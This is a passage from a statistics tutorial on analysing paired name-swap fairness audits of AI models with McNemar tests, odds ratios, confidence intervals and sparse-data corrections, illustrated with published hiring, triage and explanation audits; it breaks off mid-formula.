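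The better argument for the exact test is that it is valid at any sample size. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of a request affects AI agents that handle email, used it for this reason. In the study's 114 comparisons on one set of emails, the median number of discordant pairs was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. The alternative was a bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times and recalculates the average difference each time. *Lost in the Request* warns that when only a few pairs disagree, a bootstrap over all items is too likely to find an effect. For example, with a 7-to-1 split in a large set of items, the study's bootstrap formula would give a p-value of about 0.035, while the exact test gives 0.070.

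The two camps disagree largely about which studies to average over when calculating the false-alarm rate. With 24 discordant pairs, a fair coin gives a split of 18 to 6 or more uneven 2.3% of the time, and 17 to 7 or more uneven 6.4% of the time, so no cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The exact test rejects only when the split is at least as uneven as 18 to 6, so its false-alarm rate is 2.3%. The asymptotic and mid-p tests also reject at 17 to 7, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.043, so their false-alarm rate is 6.4% among audits with exactly 24 discordant pairs.

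But another audit of the same model would probably produce a different number of discordant pairs. All three tests have a false-alarm rate of 3.5% with 23 pairs and 4.3% with 25. Averaged over totals of 23, 24 and 25, the rate is 4.7% for the asymptotic and mid-p tests and 3.4% for the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues average over all the totals that a study could have produced. Someone who thinks the false-alarm rate should hold for the 24 discordant pairs actually observed will reject that average and prefer the exact test.

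For most audits the average seems the more useful standard, since the auditor does not choose the number of discordant pairs and a regulator reading many audits will see many different totals. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018), p-values should ideally be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. Mid-p values come close to this and average 0.5. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, notes that the mid-p version is often preferred in small and moderate samples. An auditor whose finding could lead to a legal accusation may reasonably want the guarantee, and can get it by using about a seventh more pairs.

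Some studies choose between forms of the test according to the number of discordant pairs. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge of MRI scanning, uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test for 25 or more. Switching gains little because the corrected test approximates the exact one and is just as conservative.

### An interval for the discordant-pair rate

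The discordant-pair rate is an ordinary proportion, 24 out of 1,000, so the Wilson formula applies, with 24 in place of b, 976 in place of c and 1,000 in place of m. It gives an interval of 1.62% to 3.55%, which extends further above 2.4% than below it, as is sensible for a rate near zero. The Wald interval, 1.45% to 3.35%, is symmetrical, and its lower limit can fall below zero when disagreements are rarer. *MRI-Eval* uses Wilson intervals for all its proportions.

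This interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a sample of 1,000 applications instead of every application the model might receive. Like the other formulas here, it assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false if many of them come from the same résumé.

### Intervals for the net difference

A confidence interval for the net difference is harder to compute, because the difference depends on both how many pairs disagree and how they split. The net difference equals the discordant-pair rate multiplied by 2θ − 1, which is 2.4% × 0.5 = 1.2 percentage points in the running example.

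A confidence interval for the difference has to account for uncertainty in the discordant-pair rate as well as in θ, because another 1,000 applications might produce 16 discordant pairs or 35. Putting the Clopper–Pearson limits for θ, 53.3% and 90.2%, into the formula above with the rate fixed at 2.4% gives 0.16 to 1.93 points, but this treats the rate as known. Newcombe tested this method on 9,100 combinations of true values, with 10 to 100 pairs, and found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 78% of the time on average. The same limits for θ work well for the odds ratio, which does not depend on how many pairs disagree.

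The Wald interval allows for both kinds of uncertainty:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

For the running example, the interval is 1.2 ± 0.96 points, or 0.24 to 2.16. The sign under the square root is easy to get wrong. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, found that a well-known medical statistics textbook had a plus in place of the first minus, which made the textbook's interval for a study of marijuana and sleep too wide.

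Newcombe's own interval starts with a Wilson interval for each approval rate. Version A's rate is 43.8%, with limits of 40.8% and 46.9%, and version B's is 42.6%, with limits of 39.6% and 45.7%. To find the lower limit of the difference, take the distance from A's rate down to its lower limit, d, and the distance from B's rate up to its upper limit, u. The lower limit is then

(b − c)/n − √(d² − 2φdu + u²),

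where φ is the correlation between the two decisions, with a small correction. The upper limit uses the other two distances. Here φ is 0.95 and the interval is 0.22 to 2.18 points. With φ set to zero, as if the two versions had gone to different applicants, it would be −3.1 to 5.5 points, and the audit would have found nothing.

Tango's interval contains every true difference λ that a test would not reject. The test statistic is

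Z = (b − c − nλ)/√(n[2q + λ(1 − λ)]),

where q is the best estimate of the probability of a B-only result if the true difference is λ. It is the larger root of

2nq² + [(2n − b + c)λ − b − c]q − cλ(1 − λ) = 0.

Z equals 1.96 at λ = 0.26 points and −1.96 at λ = 2.30 points, and these two values, found numerically, are the limits of the 95% confidence interval. When λ is zero, q is (b + c)/2n and Z becomes (b − c)/√(b + c), the asymptotic McNemar statistic.

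| Method | 95% limits for the net difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0.24 to 2.16 |
| Newcombe | 0.22 to 2.18 |
| Tango | 0.26 to 2.30 |

The three intervals nearly agree here, but the Wald interval is much less dependable. In Newcombe's evaluation, it contained the true difference 85% of the time on average, against 97% for Newcombe's interval. In Tango's simulations with 30 to 80 pairs, coverage ranged from 80% to 95% for the Wald interval and from 94% to 98% for Tango's interval.

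The textbook chapter *Categorical data and contingency tables* (2012) recommends the Wald interval for large samples and Newcombe's for small ones. In a swap test, a sample counts as large only if it has many discordant pairs. Newcombe examined studies with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, of which at most about 50 were likely to be discordant, and found that the Wald interval's coverage fell as low as 40%.

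*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar warning about language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve used to compute the Wald interval. Bayesian intervals combine the data with a prior distribution for each model's accuracy. In the paper's simulations of paired comparisons, they did about as well as Wald intervals when the two models were equally accurate, and better as the gap in accuracy grew.

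### When the test and the interval disagree

When a p-value below 0.05 appears beside a 95% interval that includes 1, often both are correct but were computed by different methods. Fay constructs an example with 44 pairs, in which b is 2 and c is 9. The asymptotic p-value is 0.035, the continuity-corrected one is 0.070 and the exact one is 0.065. The exact interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.023 to 1.07, which is consistent with the exact test but not with the asymptotic one.

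Calculating the other intervals for the same data shows which results belong together:

| Method | p-value | 95% limits for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic McNemar and Wilson | 0.035 | 0.054 to 0.91 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 0.033 to 0.93 |
| Wald on the log scale | 0.054 | 0.048 to 1.03 |
| Exact and Clopper–Pearson | 0.065 | 0.023 to 1.07 |

The Wilson interval excludes an odds ratio of 1 when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 1/2, with the standard error computed at θ = 1/2. The asymptotic McNemar test uses the same criterion, so the two always agree. The log-scale Wald interval instead estimates its standard error from the observed counts, so it can include 1 when the McNemar test is significant, as it does here.

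The Wald interval for the net difference errs in the opposite direction. Its standard error subtracts (b − c)²/n under the square root, while the McNemar statistic does not, so the interval can exclude zero when the asymptotic McNemar test falls just short of significance. In Fay's example, the interval runs from −29.9 to −1.9 points. An auditor who used Wald intervals for both measures would therefore use the same eleven discordant pairs to report an interval for the net difference that excludes zero and an interval for the odds ratio that includes 1.

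*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of AI-written analytics code, reports exact McNemar p-values with bootstrap intervals for the difference in accuracy. These methods could conflict in a similar way. In the earlier example of a 7-to-1 split, such a bootstrap interval would exclude zero even though the exact p-value is 0.070.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019) treat an estimate, its confidence interval and its p-value as a set, called a frequentist triple, so that statisticians can judge whether the three are compatible. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, warns that an exact p-value can be significant even when the exact interval reported with it includes the value for no effect, because there are several ways to define "at least as extreme" in a two-sided test. For the exact McNemar test, these definitions all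 give the same p-value because the null distribution is symmetric, but they give different intervals. Fay's software uses the Clopper–Pearson interval by default because it limits the error on each side to 2.5%.

An auditor can avoid these conflicts by choosing a test and its matching intervals before seeing the results. The asymptotic test goes with the Wilson interval for the odds ratio and Tango's interval for the net difference, and the mid-p test goes with the mid-p interval. The exact test goes with the Clopper–Pearson interval for the odds ratio. For the net difference, Fay and Lumbard's *Exact McNemar (Paired Binary) Test with Difference in Proportions* supplies a compatible interval through melding, which combines separate confidence procedures into one. Their function returns this interval along with the exact McNemar p-value. It runs faster than the exact unconditional methods,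 although those may have more power. In the running example, the exact p-value is 0.023, so the melded 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

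## What goes wrong when discordant pairs are few?

The running example's interval for the odds ratio is wide because only 24 of its 1,000 pairs disagree. Adding applications that get the same answer under both names would not narrow it, because the precision of b/c depends on the number of discordant pairs, b + c, and not on the total number of pairs, n.

Suppose an auditor tests a million applications and swapping the name changes five decisions, all in favour of name A. The discordant-pair rate is five per million, with a Wilson interval of about two to twelve per million, which is strong evidence that the name almost never changes this model's decisions. But the odds ratio is estimated from only the five discordant pairs, so an audit of 100 applications with the same five disagreements would be just as informative about it.

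With few discordant pairs, the confidence interval for the odds ratio is very wide. If three-quarters of the discordant pairs favour A, the odds ratio is 3, and its exact 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 157 with four pairs, from 0.54 to 30 with eight and from 1.14 to 9.23 with 24.

Splitting the data into subgroups makes the problem worse. IARC's cancer data had 63 pairs, of which 18 were discordant for gall-bladder disease, with a ratio of 2.6. The chapter holds high blood pressure constant by keeping only the 32 pairs in which both women had it or neither did. Eight discordant pairs remain, split 7 to 1, and the ratio rises to 7.0. The exact interval for 7 to 1 is 0.90 to 315, which includes 2.6, so the rise could be due to chance rather than to the control for blood pressure. Among the pairs in which both women had high blood pressure, only one discordant pair is left, so the only possible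 estimates are zero and infinity. An auditor who splits the results of a name swap by occupation or region can also be left with too few discordant pairs for a useful estimate.

### When one count is zero

With b = 5 and c = 0, the ratio b/c is infinite. Conditional logistic regression doesn't help, because the likelihood, θ⁵, keeps rising as θ approaches 1, so no finite odds ratio maximizes it. The log-scale Wald interval also fails, because its standard error contains 1/c.

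The exact methods still work when all five discordant pairs go the same way. A fair coin gives five heads or five tails in two of 32 sequences, so the exact p-value is 0.0625. The lower limit for θ solves θ⁵ = 0.025, which gives 47.8%, or odds of 0.92. The upper limit is 100%, so the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.92 to infinity. An infinite upper limit is reasonable here because a true odds ratio of 1,000 would nearly always produce a 5-to-0 split.

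To get a finite estimate, many analysts use the Haldane–Anscombe correction, which adds 0.5 to both counts. The corrected odds ratio is 5.5/0.5 = 11. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/5.5 + 1/0.5) = 1.48, so the Wald interval is 0.61 to 199.

That estimate depends mostly on the constant. Adding 1 to each count would give 6, and adding 0.1 would give 51. The upper limit of 199 also comes from adding 0.5, because the five pairs alone don't rule out any higher odds ratio.

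When c is zero, the corrected odds ratio is 2b + 1. A single discordant pair in favour of A therefore gives 1.5/0.5 = 3.0, the same as the running example's 18/6, and the two audits would look identical in a table that lists only odds ratios. But the running example has 24 discordant pairs, whereas a single pair would give either 3 or 1/3 even if the name had no effect. The corrected interval for the single pair is 0.12 to 74, and the exact p-value is 1.

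A zero count is less of a problem when the other count is large. If 25 discordant pairs all favour A, the raw ratio is still infinite, but the exact lower limit is 6.3, so the auditor can be confident that the effect is large without knowing how large.

### The smallest possible p-value

The most uneven split of m discordant pairs is m to 0, which has a two-sided exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so an audit with five or fewer discordant pairs cannot find a significant effect at the 5% level with this test, however biased the model is.

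The exact McNemar test uses the same calculation as the sign test, which counts pluses and minuses. *Critical Values for the Sign Test*, a table from an Addison-Wesley statistics textbook, shows that no result can be significant at the two-sided 5% level with five or fewer signs.

A few more pairs make significance possible, but only for very uneven splits:

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven significant split | Exact p-value | b/c at that split |
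|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | Infinite |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.008 | Infinite |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 18 to 6 | 0.023 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 0.033 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 | 1.6 |

The other forms of the test can reach significance with fewer discordant pairs. The mid-p value for a 5-to-0 split is 0.031. The asymptotic test gives p = 0.046 for a 4-to-0 split, but a fair coin tossed four times has a one in eight chance of landing the same way every time, so that p-value is not good evidence.

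Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test, even for small samples. They base this advice on averages over all the results a study could have produced. In their 2,525 scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, the average false-alarm rate was 0.9% for the exact test, 2.1% for the mid-p test and 3.5% for the asymptotic test.

Such averages help much less with a single result that rests on four or five pairs, where the exact p-value is the safer guide. In *Instability Floors*, a study of noise in audits of clinical AI agents, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the exact test is valid even with one run per version, as long as the cases are independent.

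### Why significant estimates are too large

The last column of the table has an unpleasant consequence. With eight discordant pairs, only an 8-to-0 split is significant, and its corrected odds ratio is 8.5/0.5 = 17. Every significant result in favour of A therefore has an estimate of 17, whatever the true odds ratio is:

| True odds ratio | Chance of an 8-to-0 split for A | Corrected estimate | Exaggeration |
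|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 17 | 11 times |
| 2 | 3.9% | 17 | 8.5 times |
| 3 | 10% | 17 | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 23% | 17 | 3.4 times |
| 17 | 63% | 17 | None |

The corrected estimate is right only if the true odds ratio is 17. A smaller effect rarely reaches significance, and when it does, the estimate is several times too large. If auditors test many models this way and publicise only the significant results, readers will greatly overestimate the typical effect.

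The same thing happens with the 24 discordant pairs of the running example, though less severely. Its 18 to 6 split is the least uneven split that is significant under the exact test, so every significant result favoring A from 24 pairs has an odds ratio of at least 3.0. If the true odds ratio were 1.5, such an audit would have about a 10% chance of a significant result, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true value. The running example's p-value of 0.023 is decent evidence that the name matters, but its estimate of 3.0 is weaker evidence of how much, particularly if the auditor would have reported nothing after a 17 to 7 split.

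Burstyn and colleagues call this exaggeration "effect size magnification". They distinguish it from the small-sample bias of odds ratios, which exists even without selection and which selection makes worse.

### Bias without selection

The bias arises because moving one pair from c to b raises b/c more than moving one from b to c lowers it. If b is 18 and c is 6, the ratio is 3. Moving one pair from b to c gives 17/7 = 2.4, a fall of 0.6, while moving one from c to b gives 19/5 = 3.8, a rise of 0.8. Overestimates are therefore larger than underestimates, and the average estimate is too high.

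If the true odds ratio is 3 and each audit has 24 discordant pairs, the estimate b/c averages 3.7 across audits, excluding the one in a thousand where c is zero. Including those audits makes the average infinite. Jewell analysed this bias for matched data in 1984.

Odds ratio estimates from unpaired tables are also too high on average. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, drew 50,000 samples of 100 people from each of three imaginary populations. The estimates averaged 1.63 for a true odds ratio of 1.49, 3.76 for 3.36, and 11.15 for 9.33. Liu leaves out samples with a zero cell, treating them as rare. This is harmless for large samples, but in an audit with eight discordant pairs and a true odds ratio of 3, c is zero 10% of the time, and discarding those audits would remove the strongest results.

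Whether adding 0.5 corrects the bias depends on the scale. Liu, writing about the odds ratio itself, notes that it can improve confidence intervals but that statisticians do not generally use it as a bias correction. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* describes it as the standard bias correction for the logarithm of the odds ratio. With 24 discordant pairs and a true odds ratio of 3, the logarithm of the corrected estimate averages 1.100, almost exactly the logarithm of 3, but the corrected ratio itself still averages 3.4.

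To correct the ratio itself, an auditor can use b/(c + 1). Its average is the true odds ratio multiplied by 1 − θ^m, which is 2.997 in this example. Liu describes a similar correction by Jewell for unpaired tables, which adds 1 to each count in the denominator. Another statistician, Becker, objected to Jewell's correction. In a swap test, the drawback of b/(c + 1) is that exchanging the labels A and B does not simply invert the estimate. The running example gives 18/7 = 2.57 in favour of A, but exchanging the labels gives 6/19, which corresponds to 3.17 in favour of the same name. Adding 0.5 to both counts avoids this problem, so it is usually the better choice.

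Comparing the estimates shows when the data are too sparse to support any of them:

| Counts (b, c) | b/c | (b + 0.5)/(c + 0.5) | b/(c + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Infinite | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 0 | Infinite | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| 7, 1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 18, 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 985, 1,234 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In *Small sample bias and corrections for conditional maximum likelihood odds ratio estimators* (2000), Greenland compares several corrections for matched pairs and proposes using them to diagnose small-sample problems. The paper's exact calculations suggest that small-sample bias may be more common than people realise.

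Epidemiologists call the general problem sparse data bias, which Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016) described as "hiding in plain sight" in *Sparse data bias*. According to *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023), it appears when a regression has too few people at some combination of outcome and explanatory variable, and most epidemiological studies have ignored it. It can produce impossibly large estimates. *Modeling mortality risk in patients with severe COVID-19 from Mexico*, a commentary, criticises a study that reported an odds ratio of 193 for needing a mechanical ventilator, with an interval of 43 to 878.

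Conditional logistic regression corrects the squared odds ratio that ordinary regression estimates for matched pairs, but it does not remove this bias. In *Problems due to Small Samples and Sparse Data in Conditional Logistic Regression*, Greenland, Schwartzbaum and Finkle (2000) warn that the method relies on large samples and can be considerably biased when some kinds of matched set are rare or the model has too many parameters. In a swap test, the rare kind is usually the discordant pairs that change in the less common direction.

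Averaging the results of many small audits does not remove the bias either. In *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size*, Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009) found in simulations that small samples systematically bias odds ratios away from 1, and warned that pooling small studies without allowing for this can mislead. If an auditor has ten small batches of applications for the same model, adding up the discordant counts and calculating one ratio gives a far less biased estimate than averaging ten ratios.

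### Penalties and priors

Adding half a pair to each side gives the same formula as a more general method, which Firth proposed in 1993 to reduce bias in regression estimates. The method multiplies the likelihood by a penalty equal to the square root of the information that the data carry about the coefficients. For discordant pairs, the penalty is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)). It is largest at θ = 1/2 and falls to zero as θ approaches 0 or 1, which keeps the estimated coefficient finite.

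The penalised likelihood is

θ^b (1 − θ)^c × √(θ(1 − θ)) = θ^(b + 0.5) (1 − θ)^(c + 0.5).

Firth's method uses the likelihood that would result from adding 0.5 to each discordant count, b and c, so its estimate of the odds ratio is (b + 0.5)/(c + 0.5). *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression* shows that an older regression correction, by Schaefer, likewise reduces in the simplest case to a result that Haldane had already published. Firth's method is more useful than adding 0.5 by hand when a regression includes other variables, such as occupation or the model tested.

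An auditor who uses Firth's penalty still has to choose a confidence interval. When the discordant pairs split 5 to 0, the penalised estimate of the odds ratio is 11. The Wald interval is 0.61 to 199, while the profile interval, which contains every odds ratio whose penalised log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, is about 1.25 to 1,440. Only the profile interval excludes 1. With so few pairs, the auditor has to report which interval was used and should be wary of any conclusion that depends on that choice.

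In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst states the added information explicitly as a prior distribution for θ, which describes the values that are plausible before the audit, and combines it with the data. Beta distributions are convenient priors because a Beta(α, α) prior and counts b and c give a Beta(b + α, c + α) posterior, as if the analyst had already seen α pairs in each direction. A larger α pulls the estimated odds ratio more strongly towards 1.

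Here are the results for a 5-to-0 split under two priors:

| Prior for θ | Central 95% of the prior, as odds ratios | Posterior median | Posterior 95% interval | Probability that the swap favours A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.026 to 39 | 8.2 | 1.18 to 236 | 98% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.41 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.68 to 3.5 | 85% |

The Beta(1, 1) prior treats all values of θ as equally likely, so it gives odds ratios above 39 or below 1/39 a combined probability of 5%, which is high for a change of name. Beta(10, 10) assumes that large effects are unlikely, which seems closer to what auditors find with name swaps. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the four models whose counts appear above had ratios between 0.69 and 0.97. Beta(10, 10) would be a poor choice for a swap that people expect to have a large effect, such as removing a required qualification.

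With only five discordant pairs, the conclusion depends mainly on the prior. The prior still has some effect in the running example, where the posterior medians are about 2.8 and 1.8. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 2,219 discordant pairs, both priors give 0.80. An auditor with few discordant pairs can choose a prior before seeing the data and also show the result under a second one. If the two results differ as much as they do for the 5-to-0 split, the audit has not measured the size of the effect.

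### The rule of 25

*MRI-Eval* switches from the exact test to a chi-squared approximation at 25 discordant pairs, as many guides recommend. The statistics program SPSS also uses this threshold, applying the binomial distribution if fewer than 25 cases change value, according to IBM's manual page *MCNEMAR Subcommand (NPAR TESTS command)*.

The number 25 may come from printed tables. Addison-Wesley's table of critical values stops at 25 signs, and a note below it gives a normal approximation for larger samples. Sarty's *Sign Test Critical Values Table* (2020) also stops at 25. A researcher without a computer would have looked up the exact answer for up to 25 signs and used the approximation for more. This origin is plausible, but the tables don't prove it.

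Other sources use different thresholds. IARC suggests the exact test if either count is below ten, so a split of 30 to 5 would need it under that rule but not under the rule of 25. Simfit's *mcnemar test*, a page for another statistics program, recommends considering a binomial test for 20 or fewer discordant pairs.

Computing time no longer justifies any of these limits, so an auditor can use the same form of the test at every sample size. Huesing (2010), in *Problem applying McNemar's*, timed a binomial test with 100,000 trials to show how quickly it runs.

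Nothing changes abruptly at 25 discordant pairs. For a split of 18 to 7, the asymptotic p-value is 0.028 and the exact one is 0.043. The ratio is 2.6, with an exact interval of 1.02 to 7.3, hardly narrower than the running example's. A split of 18 to 7 is the least uneven split of 25 pairs that reaches significance, so every significant result in favour of A has a ratio of at least 2.6. The 25-pair rule concerns only how accurately an approximation reproduces a p-value, so an audit that meets it can still have a badly exaggerated estimate or a zero count.

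### What percentages conceal

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) followed common practice in handling sparse counts in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They asked five language models to explain adverse decisions, such as a refused loan or a rejected law school application, in plain language. The models received the applicant's details, along with scores showing which ones had mattered most to the decision. In one set of comparisons, the researchers swapped a single protected attribute, such as race or health, and checked whether the explanation changed. They had 100 cases from each of four data sets.

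For yes/no measures, such as whether an explanation mentions the applicant's race, they used the exact McNemar test when there were fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test otherwise. They calculated the odds ratio as b/c, adding 0.5 to both counts only if one was zero. They skipped comparisons with fewer than five complete pairs, but five pairs are still too few for an exact p-value below 0.05.

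Correcting only tables with a zero count does not reduce the bias in other sparse tables. A split of 7 to 1 keeps its odds ratio of 7.0, while adding 0.5 to each count would give 5.0. Van den Bulck and colleagues always added 0.5 when they compared language models with each other, so the same two counts would give different odds ratios in different parts of the study.

The published tables of significant results report percentages and p-values adjusted for multiple testing, but not odds ratios or discordant counts. Readers can sometimes work out the counts. For example, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of its explanations for 43 students in poor health, and in none after a swap to "very good" health. Since 27.9% of 43 is 12, the discordant split is 12 to 0, which gives a corrected odds ratio of 25 and an exact interval of 2.8 to infinity.

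In other cases the percentages are not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part in the decision. It did so for 38% of 50 non-white law school applicants, and for 10% of the same applicants after a swap to white. These percentages correspond to 19 and 5 explanations, but the published figures do not show how many of the five applicants had also received the disclaimer before the swap. Six tables are possible:

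| Disclaimer only before the swap | Disclaimer only after the swap | Odds ratio under the study's rule | Unadjusted exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 29 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.0005 |
| 16 | 2 | 8.0 | 0.0013 |
| 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 0.0026 |
| 18 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.0043 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.0066 |

The swap clearly reduced the disclaimers in all six tables, by a net 28 percentage points in each. But the odds ratio could be anything from 3.8 to 29, and the discordant-pair rate anything from 28% to 48%.

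A third result leaves even the choice of test unclear. Changing 57 students' health from good to bad raised the number of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that mentioned health from 1 to 25. If the one student whose explanation mentioned health before the change is among those 25, the discordant pairs split 24 to 0, so the exact test applies and the odds ratio is 49. Otherwise they split 25 to 1, so the chi-squared test applies and the odds ratio is 25. Readers can recover the missing counts by rerunning the analysis on the explanations and extracted data that Van den Bulck and colleagues released, but they wouldn't have to if b and c were printed beside each pair of percentages.

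## Why can the discordant-pair rate and the odds ratio point to different conclusions?

Either the discordant-pair rate or the odds ratio can be high while the other is low, as in these four imaginary screening models, each tested on 1,000 applications:

| Changed decisions | Accepted under both | b | c | Rejected under both | Discordant-pair rate | b/c | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
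| Few, balanced | 400 | 10 | 10 | 580 | 2% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Few, lopsided | 400 | 18 | 2 | 580 | 2% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Many, balanced | 300 | 150 | 150 | 400 | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Many, lopsided | 300 | 270 | 30 | 400 | 30% | 9.0 | 24 |

The name rarely matters whether 20 changed predictions split 10 to 10 or 18 to 2. Neither group gains from the even split, but in the 18-to-2 split the name nearly always helps A when it matters. The odds ratio for that split is 9, with an exact interval from 2.2 to 80.

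With 150 changes in each direction, both names have an approval rate of 45% and the McNemar p-value is 1, but 30% of applicants would get a different answer under the other name. These changes may be noise, or the model may favour A for some applicants and B for others. If the same 300 changes are split 270 to 30, the approval rates are 57% and 33%, and a simple comparison of those rates would reveal the gap.

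Both lopsided models have an odds ratio of 9, although one costs version B a net 16 acceptances and the other 240. The ratio depends only on the share of changes that favour A, which is 90% in both. It measures how consistently the changes go one way, not how many people they affect. To get the net difference, an auditor needs the rate as well:

net difference = discordant-pair rate × (odds ratio − 1)/(odds ratio + 1).

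For an odds ratio of 9, the fraction is 0.8, which gives 1.6 percentage points at a discordant-pair rate of 2% and 24 percentage points at a rate of 30%.

### Contrasts in emergency triage

Real audits produce similar contrasts. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five language models 9,346 cases based on emergency department records, each in a male and a female version with a matching first name. The models rated each version's urgency on a five-level scale. In this table, version A is the male one and a more urgent rating counts as favourable. The net differences come from the formula above.

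| Model | Discordant-pair rate | b/c (95% interval) | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to reason step by step | 57.5% | 1.35 (1.28 to 1.43) | 8.6 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance that a discordant-pair rate above 15% would indicate systematic bias. With the ordinary prompt, Nemotron exceeds that threshold and DeepSeek does not. But DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent more than twice as often as the male version, while Nemotron's roughly 4,100 changes are split almost evenly between the two directions. Mistral-Small-3.2, another model in the audit, has the same odds ratio as Nemotron, 0.92, but a discordant-pair rate of only 12.7%.

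When the prompt told DeepSeek to reason step by step, the net difference about doubled, even though the odds ratio appeared to improve, falling from 2.15 to 1.35. The difference grew because nearly five times as many pairs were discordant. The published gap between men and women in the share of cases rated at the two most urgent levels also grew, from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

When the patient's name, age and gender were removed, DeepSeek's discordant-pair rate barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, but its odds ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. An auditor who looked only at the rate would have concluded that the blinding did nothing. Without those details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so the remaining changes are presumably run-to-run noise.

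The measures can also rank two sets of patients differently. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to reproduce recorded triage decisions and then swapped the patient's sex. The swap changed 8.4% of predictions for a French hospital and 28.2% for a US one, with net differences of 1.1 and 2.2 percentage points against the female version. These figures imply odds ratios of about 1.30 and 1.17. The US data therefore show more bias by the discordant-pair rate and the net difference, but less by the odds ratio.

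### An infinite odds ratio from half a point

Suppose a deterministic model scores applications from 0 to 100 and accepts those that score at least 70. The name in version A adds half a point to every score. If the version B scores of 1,000 applications are spread evenly over the range, about five fall between 69.5 and 70, and those applications succeed only under A. None succeed only under B, because every score is higher under A. So b is about 5, c is 0 and the odds ratio is infinite.

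The odds ratio would be infinite for a bonus of any size, as long as at least one application crossed the cut-off. The discordant-pair rate depends on the size of the bonus, because it equals the share of applications that the bonus lifts over the cut-off. A half-point bonus gives a rate of 0.5%, and a five-point bonus gives 5%. The rate also depends on where the scores cluster. If 200 applications scored 69.8, a half-point bonus would change at least 200 decisions.

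Adding 0.5 to both counts does not solve this. The corrected ratio is 11 here, but with 10,000 such applications there would be about 50 changes and the corrected ratio would be about 101, even though the name would still be worth half a point.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a small, consistent shift of this kind in a real model. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so few were close enough to zero for the answer to change. If the log-odds had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the shift would have changed 1.0% to 1.3% of the answers. In the experiment, the gender swap changed the answer 0.7 percentage points more often than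 a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. Judged by this rate alone, the model would seem nearly unbiased, even though the shift in log-odds was far too consistent to be chance.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also found that most changes happen near the cut-off. They tested models that compare two answers to a question and return a probability for each. Across most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Many shifts did not change the verdict. For instance, when a note claimed that most people preferred one answer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Strong cues, such as rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, reversed even confident verdicts.

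### How temperature changes the odds ratio

A language model that answers with a single sampled word behaves more like the cut-off model as its temperature falls. Temperature (T) is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns every possible token a raw score, called a logit. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the software divides the logits by T before it converts them into probabilities.

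At T = 1, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Dividing both logits by T divides this difference by T as well. If the log-odds for application i at T = 1 are αᵢ under version B and αᵢ + β under version A, then at temperature T:

- log-odds under B = αᵢ/T
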